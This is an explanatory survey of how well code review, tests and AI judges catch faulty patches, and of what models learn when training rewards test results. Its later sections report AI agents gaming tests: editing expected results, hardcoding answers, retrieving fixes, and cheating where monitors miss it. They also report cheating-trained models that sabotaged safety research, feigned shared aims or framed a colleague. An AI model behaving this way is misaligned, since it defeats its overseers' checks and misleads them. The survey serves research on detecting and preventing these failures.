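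Among the professionals, code readers found 16 percentage points more of the faults than the average for the two kinds of testing, and about 1.5 more faults per hour, even though the programs had no comments. Among the students, code readers did no better than functional testers.

The methods also found different faults. Readers found more *interface faults*, where one part of a program uses another part wrongly, such as by passing it the wrong value. Functional testers found more *control faults*, where a program takes the wrong branch. Both groups found more omissions than structural testers did. When checking a program with omissions, 44% of structural testers found none. This is to be expected, because structural testers choose inputs to exercise the code that exists.

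The testers noticed only 70% of the faults that their own tests had made visible in the output, because they had to compare the outputs with the specification by eye. A modern unit test makes this comparison automatically, so the experiment underestimates how well testing detects a fault once an input triggers it, but not how hard it is to think of that input.

Other experiments were less favourable to reading. Lott and Rombach survey two earlier ones. In Hetzel's 1976 experiment, 39 students and professionals found fewer faults by reading than by testing, although the program affected the results more than the method did. In 1978 Myers gave 59 IBM developers a 63-statement program with 15 faults. Teams who inspected the code did about as well as individual testers but took longer per fault, and on average the participants found only a third of the faults. Roper, Wood and Miller repeated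 the comparison with 47 students in *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*. They found the methods broadly similar, and the results depended on the program and its faults.

The worst result for code reading comes from Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*. They ran the experiment eight times, with a total of 455 students, on C programs of 146 to 209 lines. The two testing methods exposed 79% and 78% of the faults on average. Readers, who took part in six of the runs, found 47%.

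However, the scoring favoured the testers. They got credit for writing a test that would expose a fault, even if they didn't notice the wrong output, while readers had to report the fault. If these testers had overlooked visible failures as often as Basili and Selby's testers did, they would have reported about 55% of the faults, still slightly more than the readers.

Juristo and colleagues also looked for types of fault that readers are good at finding, but found no stable pattern. Faults of the same type were easy to spot in one program and hard in another. Readers did almost as well as testers on one of the three programs and much worse on the other two, and the researchers could not identify why.

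These experiments do not show that either method is generally better. The professionals' results suggest that experience helps readers, but Hetzel's participants also included professionals. The evidence for using both is stronger, because each method misses many faults and the two do not always miss the same ones. All the programs were small, so the experiments provide little evidence about reviewing a patch to a project of a hundred thousand lines.

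### Patches that maintainers would not merge

In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. They accepted each one or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

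The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Without it, the gap was about 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

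The reasons for rejection fell into three main groups:

- The patch did not fix the reported problem, or had bugs of its own.
- It fixed the problem but broke other code.
- It worked but was badly written, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

Tests could in principle have caught the first two kinds. The third has to be judged by reading the code, and it became more prominent as models improved. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more that the maintainers rejected only for poor code quality. So the half that would not be merged were not all wrong.

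A single reviewer's verdict can be unreliable. Maintainers rejected about 15 of the 47 human patches, although someone on the same project had once approved each of them. They still rated the human patches 90% ready on average, so many of the rejections were probably over minor problems. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting any patch that a maintainer considered at least 80% ready. The models still scored only about half as well by that standard as they did on the tests.

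The conditions were unusual. The maintainers could not see the automated checks that normally run beside a review, which made their job harder. They ignored missing tests, which helped the models. The models had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. METR points out that better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems.

METR also assumed that the maintainers would have rejected any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues. Only one issue had a patch that the tests had wrongly rejected. This sample is too small to outweigh Aggarwal and Hu's evidence that many of the benchmark's tests are too strict.

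All five models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and METR notes that newer ones might have different results.

### Model judges on contest problems

Models now do much of the code review, and they are good at spotting obvious tricks in short programs. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench in a folder where cheating was easy, because the agents could read and edit both the visible tests and the script that ran them. Gabor and colleagues held out up to ten tests per problem and had models read each final program alongside its problem and judge it.

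On problems with fair tests, a GPT-5 judge caught every known case of cheating by two of the agents and raised one false alarm, about an honest program that contained an adjustable number. This shows that a judge can recognise blatant special-casing in a short program, but there were only 12 true cases among 308 submissions, too few to give a reliable error rate. The researchers also read only a sample of the submissions that none of their checks had flagged, so they could have missed a trick that fooled all the checks. On larger tasks, the monitors in ImpossibleBench missed at least a third of the violations.

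The held-out tests caught every program with stored answers on the fair problems. But three programs by Claude Code, then running the now outdated Claude Sonnet 4, passed every visible and held-out test with a heuristic that did not solve the general problem. One such heuristic calculates the answer for small inputs and returns 0 for all large ones, which is enough if 0 is right for most of the large inputs in the test set. Someone reading the program can see that it never calculates an answer for a large input.

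Held-out tests also flagged a few programs that involved no cheating but were too slow or mishandled an unusual input. Gabor and colleagues count these as false alarms because they were looking for cheating, but the defects still matter to a customer who wants a correct program.

### When the reviewer rewrites the program

A reviewer who suggests changes can also make a program worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 116 LiveCodeBench problems. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer that could not run code read it and submitted either the same program or a revised one.

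| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review GPT-5.5's drafts rather than the reverse. But in their own results, Claude alone solved slightly more problems than the recommended pair, at about half the cost ($0.23 per task instead of $0.44). The reviewer could write a new program, so some of the "fixes" may have come from solving the problem again rather than from finding a mistake in the draft.

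The last row is more informative about review. GPT-5.5 replaced 13 working programs with faulty ones. Running the old and new versions on a few inputs might have prevented some of those changes. Newer models have since replaced both models, so the ranking may no longer apply, but the risk of breaking a correct program remains.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared methods for improving code at equal budgets. Generating several programs and picking the best with an automatic ranking did at least as well as using a reviewer agent on measures such as complexity and security. Much of the apparent benefit of a reviewer may therefore come from the extra computation it uses.

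### Why a diff hides what is missing

A reviewer of a patch usually sees a *diff*, which shows the lines that the patch removes and adds, with a few unchanged lines around them. Suppose a booking website contains program B's leap-year rule in two places, one for the calendar and one for calculating bills. A user reports that the calendar is wrong for 2100, and an agent submits this patch:

```diff
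 def is_leap(year):
-    return year % 4 == 0
+    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

Suppose an agent corrects a leap-year calculation, but the billing code still uses the old rule. Every line of the patch is right, and the diff does not show the billing code because the agent did not touch it. To find the omission, the reviewer has to suspect that there is another leap-year calculation and search the project for it. A test that produces a bill for February 2100 would also expose it.

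Omissions are common in AI-generated bug fixes. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, studied 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix bugs in Python projects. Of these, 101 failed the official tests, and 76 of the failures left out a necessary branch, check or piece of code. The researchers then asked weaker models to review the attempts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was given only the diffs for nine of the omissions and accepted all nine. GPT-4.1 also missed most of the faults.

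Sometimes an incomplete check looks complete. In one task, an agent had to make the web framework Django reject any value other than true or false for a search option. The agent added a check that the value was not in `(True, False)`, along with a test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the check still let 1 through. The check would look sensible to a reviewer who did not think of that. Running the program with the value 1 would show the fault at once, but someone has to think to try it.

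Giving the reviewers more to read did not solve the problem. One mid-sized model caught only 17% of the omissions when given the agent's full trajectory. When given an organised summary that listed the requirements and possible omissions without checking them, the reviewers rejected more patches, both good and bad. On one set of tasks, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the bad patches with such a summary but also rejected 86% of the good ones.

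However, when a note correctly named the missing piece, even the small model's detection rate on 15 artificial omissions rose from 7% to 100%. The reviewers could recognise a fault when told what it was, but they could not reliably work out what to look for.

#### Reviewers with test results

Guo and colleagues then told the reviewers how the patches had done on the official tests. The table gives the results on 122 attempts that the researchers had not used to design the reviews.

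| Reviewer | Bad patches caught, unchecked summary | Good patches rejected, unchecked summary | Bad patches caught, test results | Good patches rejected, test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

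The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a patch counted as good if it passed the same official tests. A reviewer who repeated the test result would have scored 100%. Guo and colleagues present these figures as an upper bound, not as the performance of a usable system. Qwen 2.5 72B still rejected nearly half of the good patches, and in another part of the study small models wrote that the tests had failed when the evidence they were given showed a pass. Guo and colleagues recommend acting on a clear test result automatically instead of asking a small model to interpret it.

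A team reviewing a new patch has no official tests, so the researchers also tried a system that writes its own. It kept a new test only if the unrepaired code failed it. If the patch also failed the test, the patch was bad 82% of the time. If the patch passed, it was good 30% of the time, but 26% of all patches in the set were good, so passing one such test is almost no evidence that a patch is correct.

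When the new tests were inconclusive, the system asked Llama 3.1 8B to decide. Overall, the system caught 76% of the bad patches and rejected 66% of the good ones, which is far too many for practical use. Llama made 19 of the 21 false rejections. The study's reviewers are well behind the best current models, so its results are more useful for learning which evidence helps a reviewer than for judging how good AI review is now.

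### Checklists written from the codebase

An agent that has explored the project can tell reviewers what to look for. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an agent reads the bug report, explores the code as it was before the fix, and writes a checklist before seeing any patch. Each item has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). A second model then sees only the bug report, the diff and the checklist, and marks each item as met or not. The score is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight of all items.

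Here is how a checklist might treat the earlier patch that made an exception only for 1900, `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900`:

| Requirement | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Century years not divisible by 400 give false | 3 | no |
| Years divisible by 400 give true | 3 | yes |
| Answers for all other years stay the same | 2 | yes |
| The patch adds a test | 1 | no |

The patch scores (3 + 2)/9, or about 0.56, although it would pass a test for 1900.

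Gerek and colleagues scored 7,291 patches from fifteen systems on SWE-bench Verified. When two patches were for the same task and only one passed the official tests, the passing patch scored higher about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give 50%. But about 18% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch, and 8% of the passing patches scored no higher than the average failing one.

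Some of these disagreements came from flawed tests. Nine of the fifteen patches for the Django date field scored a perfect 1.0, although none of the fifteen returned the unexplained text "0-0-0" that the test required. In another Django task, the checklist caught a fault that the tests missed. According to the bug report, Django should stop using a table's default sort order when grouping database rows. One patch also removed sort orders that a programmer had requested explicitly, but it passed because the official tests covered only the default order. The checklist required explicit orders to keep their effect, and the judge marked that item as not met. The patch scored only 0.08, partly because other items were mistaken or the judge marked them wrongly.

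The system also made mistakes that running the code would have prevented. One patch for Astropy, an astronomy library, scored 0.94 even though it contained a malformed line that stopped the program from loading. The judge was also inconsistent. Four patches for another task made only the same one-line change to a setting, but three scored 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. Even the original fixes met every item on their checklists in only 12% of tasks, so a missed item justifies a closer look but not rejection.

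The method costs about 25 cents per checklist and about half a cent per judgment, and nobody has to set up an environment to run the project. That makes it useful where no tests exist. Its 83% agreement with existing tests does not justify replacing them, but the method can point to behaviour they do not cover.

### Reviewers that search the project and run code

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's own code reviewer, which can look through the whole project and run code before commenting on a patch, neither of which these systems could do. When GPT-5 saw only the diff, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the project and the ability to run code, it caught more serious problems with fewer false alarms, and special training improved it further.

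The team deliberately made the reviewer stay silent about some likely faults, because developers stop reading a tool that often wastes their time. It aims for comments with a high value according to this formula:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment has an 80% chance of being right about a bug that would waste an hour. Checking it takes ten minutes, and the patience lost to a false alarm is as bad as losing another ten. The comment's value is 0.8 × 60 − 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 36 minutes. A comment about a spelling mistake may be certain to be right, but if it saves one minute and takes two to deal with, its value is −1 minute.

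Inside OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the automated reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

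These figures show that developers found many of the comments worth acting on, but they don't measure accuracy, because a developer can follow bad advice or ignore a real bug. They also leave out faults that the reviewer missed or found but did not report. Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on serious problems that people had already confirmed, and it found a large share of them with far less computation than the agent had used to write the code. But that test could include only problems that somebody had noticed. With a smaller reasoning budget, the reviewer's performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human code. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may miss the same faults in both roles. The team warns developers not to treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

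### Matching the check to the fault

The evidence supports different checks for different faults:

| Fault | Most useful check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The program stores answers to many test inputs | A reading or held-out tests | Both did well on short programs |
| A line looks right but fails on an unusual value, like the Django check that accepted 1 | A test with that value | Readers tend to accept a plausible line |
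| The patch leaves something out | A comparison of the requirements with the whole project, or a test from beginning to end | The diff does not show the missing code |
| The patch damages other features | The project's full test suite, then a reader who knows what depends on the changed code | The tests for the fix may not cover those features |
| The program does not start | Running it | A judge gave the broken Astropy patch 0.94 |
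| The code works but is hard to maintain | A reading by somebody who knows the project | Tests of behaviour do not measure this |

Checking that code is secure takes more than ordinary tests. Kadam found that on SusVibes, a set of tasks in real projects, leading agents wrote code that worked but was insecure about four times in ten.

The best reviewers both read code and run it. OpenAI's reviewer reads a patch, searches for related code and runs the program to check for suspected bugs. Human maintainers normally have automated test results beside the diff, and METR had to ask them to work without these. A reader of the Django patch who wondered how Python compares 1 with `True` could have found out by running one line of code.

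## What happens when models are trained or selected on each signal

Developers use tests and reviews to judge finished programs, choose among many attempts, and train the next model. Flaws in a test or review matter more in the last two uses, because a model that makes thousands of attempts will sometimes produce a wrong program that passes, and selection or training then favours that program. In SpecBench, for example, the search selected a fake compiler over a real one.

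### Choosing among many attempts

Suppose that 10% of the programs a model writes for a task are correct and pass the tests, 2% are wrong but pass anyway, and 88% fail. A developer has the model write n programs and keeps one that passes, which is a simple form of *best-of-n selection*. Two of every twelve passing programs are wrong, so the program the developer keeps has a one-in-six chance of being wrong.

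Generating more programs makes it more likely that at least one passes the tests. The chance is 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72%, with ten programs and 99.8% with fifty. But a program that passes still has a one in six chance of being wrong.

When tasks vary in difficulty, giving the model more attempts at each task increases the share of accepted programs that are wrong. On a harder task, perhaps only 1% of programs are correct while 2% are wrong but pass, so two-thirds of accepted programs are wrong. If half the tasks are this hard and the model gets one attempt at each task, about 27% of all accepted programs are wrong. With unlimited attempts, this rises to 42%, because every hard task now yields an accepted program too.

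In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) accepted programs that passed the original tests for two sets of short Python problems, then checked them with much larger test suites. Among the accepted programs, a higher share of those from weaker models were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. When they subtracted a penalty for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts cost nothing. If a wrong program did more harm than a right one did good, the best number was sometimes zero.

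The models and tests in that study are old, but the arithmetic applies to any check that accepts some wrong programs. A proof checker avoids the problem as long as the specification is right. Reading the code may also help a little, because the wrong programs that passed followed instructions about naming and layout less well than the correct ones did.

### How training changes the mix

Selection leaves the model unchanged, while training changes what it writes. A binary test reward reinforced programs A, B and C equally, although only A was correct. The table shows two ways training could raise the example's pass rate from 12% to 60%.

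| | Correct | Wrong but passes | Fails | Share of passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 88% | 17% |
| Both kinds of passing program grow fivefold | 50% | 10% | 40% | 17% |
| A shortcut spreads faster than real solutions | 20% | 40% | 40% | 67% |

The outcome in the last row is a danger because one shortcut can work on many tasks. An agent that learns to edit the expected results can earn the reward on every task that allows the edit, whereas learning to write a correct leap-year function helps little with a sorting problem. A developer who watches only the pass rate sees 60% in both cases. The share of correct programs doubles in the last row, so a real improvement on held-out tests does not rule out a spreading shortcut.

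### Penalising shortcuts during training

*The Verification Horizon* (June 2026) reported a similar divergence when the Qwen team trained a coding agent on test results. The team had removed later changes from each project's history, since these might contain the fix, and had cut off internet access for tasks that did not need it. But agents still found shortcuts, such as reading the fix in the original pull request. In one set of training records, attempts in which the agent retrieved a solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts.

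The team therefore added a monitor that examines the agent's whole trajectory, including its network connections:

1. It compares the trajectory with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening a web page that shows the merged fix.
2. If a pattern matches, the agent receives a lower reward.
3. After each stage of training, a model reads a sample of recent trajectories and looks for new shortcuts. Those that recur go on the list.

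The next table gives the results with and without the monitor. A "clean" pass is one that did not trigger it.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with | Shortcut passes, without → with | All passes, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
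| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight points, so a leaderboard based on tests alone would rank the monitored agent lower. Without the monitor, test results stayed high late in training while clean passes dropped sharply.

The monitor that penalised the agent in training also decided which passes counted as clean in these figures. If the agent learned a shortcut that was not on the list, passes that used it would count as clean. The monitor may also have flagged some honest work, which would make the unmonitored agent look worse than it was. So the fall to 0.56% is good evidence that the agent stopped using the shortcuts on the list, but weaker evidence that it stopped using shortcuts altogether.

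A program that passes the tests through a shortcut may still be correct. For example, a patch copied from the original developer probably is. But an agent that has learned to look up fixes will be less useful on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

A better control is to train a second model in an environment without the loophole. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* did this with Qwen3-4B, which could overwrite its own tests. It compared several remedies, including penalties for detected cheating, and the best performed about as well as training with the loophole closed. This supports the general approach, but the model was small and the researchers had planted the loophole. Penalties work differently from MONA, which removes the incentive for multi-step tricks and so does not have to detect each one.

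Closing gaps between tests and instructions also helped. When the Qwen team trained only on tasks its automated judge had approved, results improved on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro and stayed about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

### Judges that reward longer code

Training against a reader can fail too. For web pages, where much of the quality is visual, the Qwen team began with a judge that received the source code, screenshots and a checklist of about 26 items per task. Over 671 tasks, the judge ranked eight models on their finished work in much the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement.

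When such judges supplied the training reward, though, the model wrote longer and longer styling and script code to raise its score. The judge that resisted this operates the page in three steps:

1. A model plans a list of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or scrolling.
2. A program carries them out in a real browser and records what happens.
3. A judge scores the recording against the checklist.

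Training with this judge also gave higher test scores. The judge was much harder to fool when it could see what the page did as well as read the source code. Because it still received the code, the experiment does not show that reading code is harmful.

The team had similar trouble with judges of entire software projects. One judge mostly read the code without running it, and approved plausible programs that were wrong. Even after the team told it to run tests, it sometimes repaired the code before judging it, or excused failed tests. Clearer instructions, including one to test each project from end to end, raised the share of tasks on which it picked the best candidate from 57.9% to 67.4%. An even longer list of rules lowered that share to 59.6%.

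The improved judge was moderately useful for choosing training examples. A small model that initially scored 11.4 reached 23.5 after training on about 9,100 examples the judge had approved, and 21.6 after training on the same number chosen at random. Training on all 19,050 available examples, good and bad, raised the score to 24.8, so on this task more data made up for the lack of filtering, although that run was also longer.

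### Graders that read and graders that run

Graders that read code need less setup than graders that run it, but *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that they can be less reliable and may react to style. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds directly. An agent wrote 26 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified, and a grader chose one. One grader ran the project's existing tests and new ones written by a model. The other was a small model trained to read the task, the agent's trajectory and the patch, and estimate whether the patch was correct.

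| Method of choosing a patch | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No choice: one attempt | 34.4% |
| Reading the patch alone | 37.6% |
| Reading the patch and the trajectory | 42.8% |
| Running tests | 43.7% |
| Reading and running combined | 51.0% |
| A perfect grader | 64.4% |

The two graders had different weaknesses. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the new tests separated the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones, so many patches tied. A few tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. The reading grader gave finer scores, but it relied heavily on what the agent wrote about its own work. In one incorrect attempt, the grader gave most of its attention to a passage that included the agent's remark that the fix worked. Reading the patch alone, which is closest to ordinary code review, improved on a single attempt by only about three points.

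The combined grader shortlists the patches with the highest reading scores, then ranks them by the number of new tests each one passed plus its reading score. Because the reading score is between 0 and 1, it only breaks ties in this ranking. For example, if three shortlisted patches pass 8, 8 and 6 tests and have reading scores of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.95, their totals are 8.3, 8.9 and 6.95, so the second patch wins.

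Later work on stronger models has also found gains from adding a reader:

- Jain reports on DeepSWE, an agent trained on test results alone (not the benchmark of the same name). It solved 42.2% of tasks in one attempt, and 59% when a combined grader chose from 16.
- Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a larger reading grader. Choosing from 32 attempts, it raised the score of a Qwen coding model from 67.0% to 74.6%. Adding its scores to a test-based training reward improved another model by three points.
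- *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) had a model choose among three patches from three different agents. The agents averaged 76.1%, its choices reached 78.2%, and a perfect choice would have reached 84.4%.
- Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, searched for better versions of an agent's software. With tests alone, the best version passed 75.0% of held-out tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark. When an AI code reviewer also graded every patch, the best version passed 82.1%.

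In the last study, the reviewer changed during the search. At set intervals, a new reviewer could replace the old one if it did better on patches with known verdicts. Later reviewers then practiced on patches the old reviewer had accepted and earned credit for rejecting them. This makes it harder for the coding agent to keep benefiting from one reviewer's blind spots.

All these studies measure success with hidden tests, and Shum and colleagues also used test results to label their grader's training patches. The gains therefore show that a reader helps predict which patches will pass, but not that it catches wrong patches that the hidden tests accept. This matters a great deal on DeepSWE, where the audit by Yao and colleagues found that more than 40% of the passing patches were wrong.

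#### Good at choosing, bad at training

Shum and colleagues also found that a grader that helps with selection can still be useless for training. Two of their early graders improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training went smoothly with the first as the reward and became unstable and collapsed with the second.

The reason is that selection uses only the top score, while training uses all of them. Suppose a grader gives a correct patch 0.95 and three wrong patches 0.90, 0.90 and 0.10. Selection picks the correct patch. Group relative policy optimization gives the correct patch an advantage of +0.67, the two high-scoring wrong patches +0.53 each, and the last one −1.73. Training therefore reinforces two wrong patches almost as strongly as the correct one and discourages only the last.

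Shum and colleagues therefore recommend two further measurements before training on a grader: how well its scores separate right patches from wrong ones overall, and how well *calibrated* those scores are. If a grader is well calibrated, about 90% of the patches it scores at about 0.9 are correct. The grader that worked was about three times as well calibrated as the one that failed. OpenAI likewise keeps the grader it uses in training separate from the reviewer it gives to developers.

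### When two checks make the same mistakes

How much a second check adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. At the rates from the opening example, 100 of 1,000 programs are correct, 20 are wrong but pass the tests, and 880 fail. A reviewer then reads the 120 that passed. Suppose this reviewer accepts 25% of all wrong programs and rejects 10% of correct ones.

If the reviewer's errors are independent of the tests' errors, the reviewer accepts a quarter of the 20 wrong programs, or 5, along with 90 correct ones. So 5 of the 95 accepted programs are wrong. But the reviewer may miss the same faults that the tests miss.

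| Reviewer's errors | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 20 | 100 | 16.7% |
| Independent of the tests' errors | 5 | 90 | 5.3% |
| Partly shared | 12 | 90 | 11.8% |
| Completely shared | 20 | 90 | 18.2% |

In the last row, the reviewer makes the results slightly worse by rejecting ten good programs and no bad ones. The reviewer's overall error rate is 25% in every case, so a team that wants to know what review adds should measure the reviewer's error rate on wrong programs that have passed the tests.

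A model that writes both a program and its tests is likely to repeat its errors, as when it writes program B and then a test that expects true for 1900. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured this effect with five models in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026). They collected wrong programs that the models had written for short Python tasks, then had the models write tests. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference. Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that few existing tests could detect.

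*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that models' mistakes were more alike than people's, and that tests written by models tended to miss the human mistakes. A team can make errors more independent by writing the tests from the specification before the code exists, and by having a person or a different model review the code.

Training can undo some of that independence. If a program must pass both the tests and the review to earn the reward, the only wrong programs rewarded are those that pass both. In the example, these are 5 in 1,000 at the start, but training makes them more common.

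### What else a model learns from gaming tests

The risk may extend beyond bad code to *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour behaves harmfully in many situations. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, looked for this in models that had learned to game coding tests. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through extra training documents, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments where those tricks worked.

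Models that learned to cheat during training also behaved badly in other situations. They sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. The model still cheats, but it is less likely to become harmful in other ways.

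Outside researchers could not repeat the study exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built a small public version using Llama-3.3-70B and 103 contest problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, as in ImpossibleBench. The model could cheat by stopping the program before the tests ran or by returning stored answers. Misalignment rose as cheating began, and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. With inoculation prompting, models that cheated scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that did not.

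Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of cheating beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented test gaming as a useful way to find weak tests. The model then spoke well of gaming and defended that view in debates, but what it said was a poor guide to how learning to cheat would affect it. After it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 in different runs, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 of models not trained on the documents.

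Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, found a less consistent effect in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models of different sizes. When the instructions described the tricks but told the models not to cheat, all four still learned to cheat in most settings. But their average misalignment stayed low, at 4% to 6% even in the worst runs.

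When training documents replaced instructions, the highest average was 12.8%. Most of that came from one test, in which the model works for a trading firm and can expand its own role by framing a human colleague. A small model did so in 65% of attempts in one run and 39% in another that differed only in its random starting point. Some models became more misaligned after training on the documents alone, before any reward for cheating. Unlike the two other groups, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

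Khursheed, Morris and Roger (November 2026) asked in *It's Just a Small Weapon* whether training a model to have good character would keep it from learning to cheat. They taught gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, a short constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. They then rewarded the resulting models and an untreated copy in coding environments where cheating was possible. On contest problems from ImpossibleBench, the untreated copy's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models learned to cheat too. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution during about a quarter of this training did not reduce their cheating.

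Some effects of the character training lasted. On short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the model without that training. On larger coding tasks, however, AI monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating, apparently because these models cheated where it was harder to spot.

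The wider effects were small. The models took harmful actions slightly more often in simulated workplaces, and severe misalignment stayed near zero. One model also lied more, but ordinary training on bug fixes had the same effect, so cheating may not be the cause. The study used a single small model, and every coding environment allowed cheating, which is unlike most real training.

In all of these studies, models rewarded for gaming some tests also gamed others. The results differed on how far the damage spread beyond coding. Anthropic found a broad effect, Jose and Stastny found a clear one, Golechha and colleagues found an uneven one, and Khursheed and colleagues found almost no severe effects. The studies used different models, tricks, instructions and misalignment tests, so comparing them does not show which of these differences explains the results.
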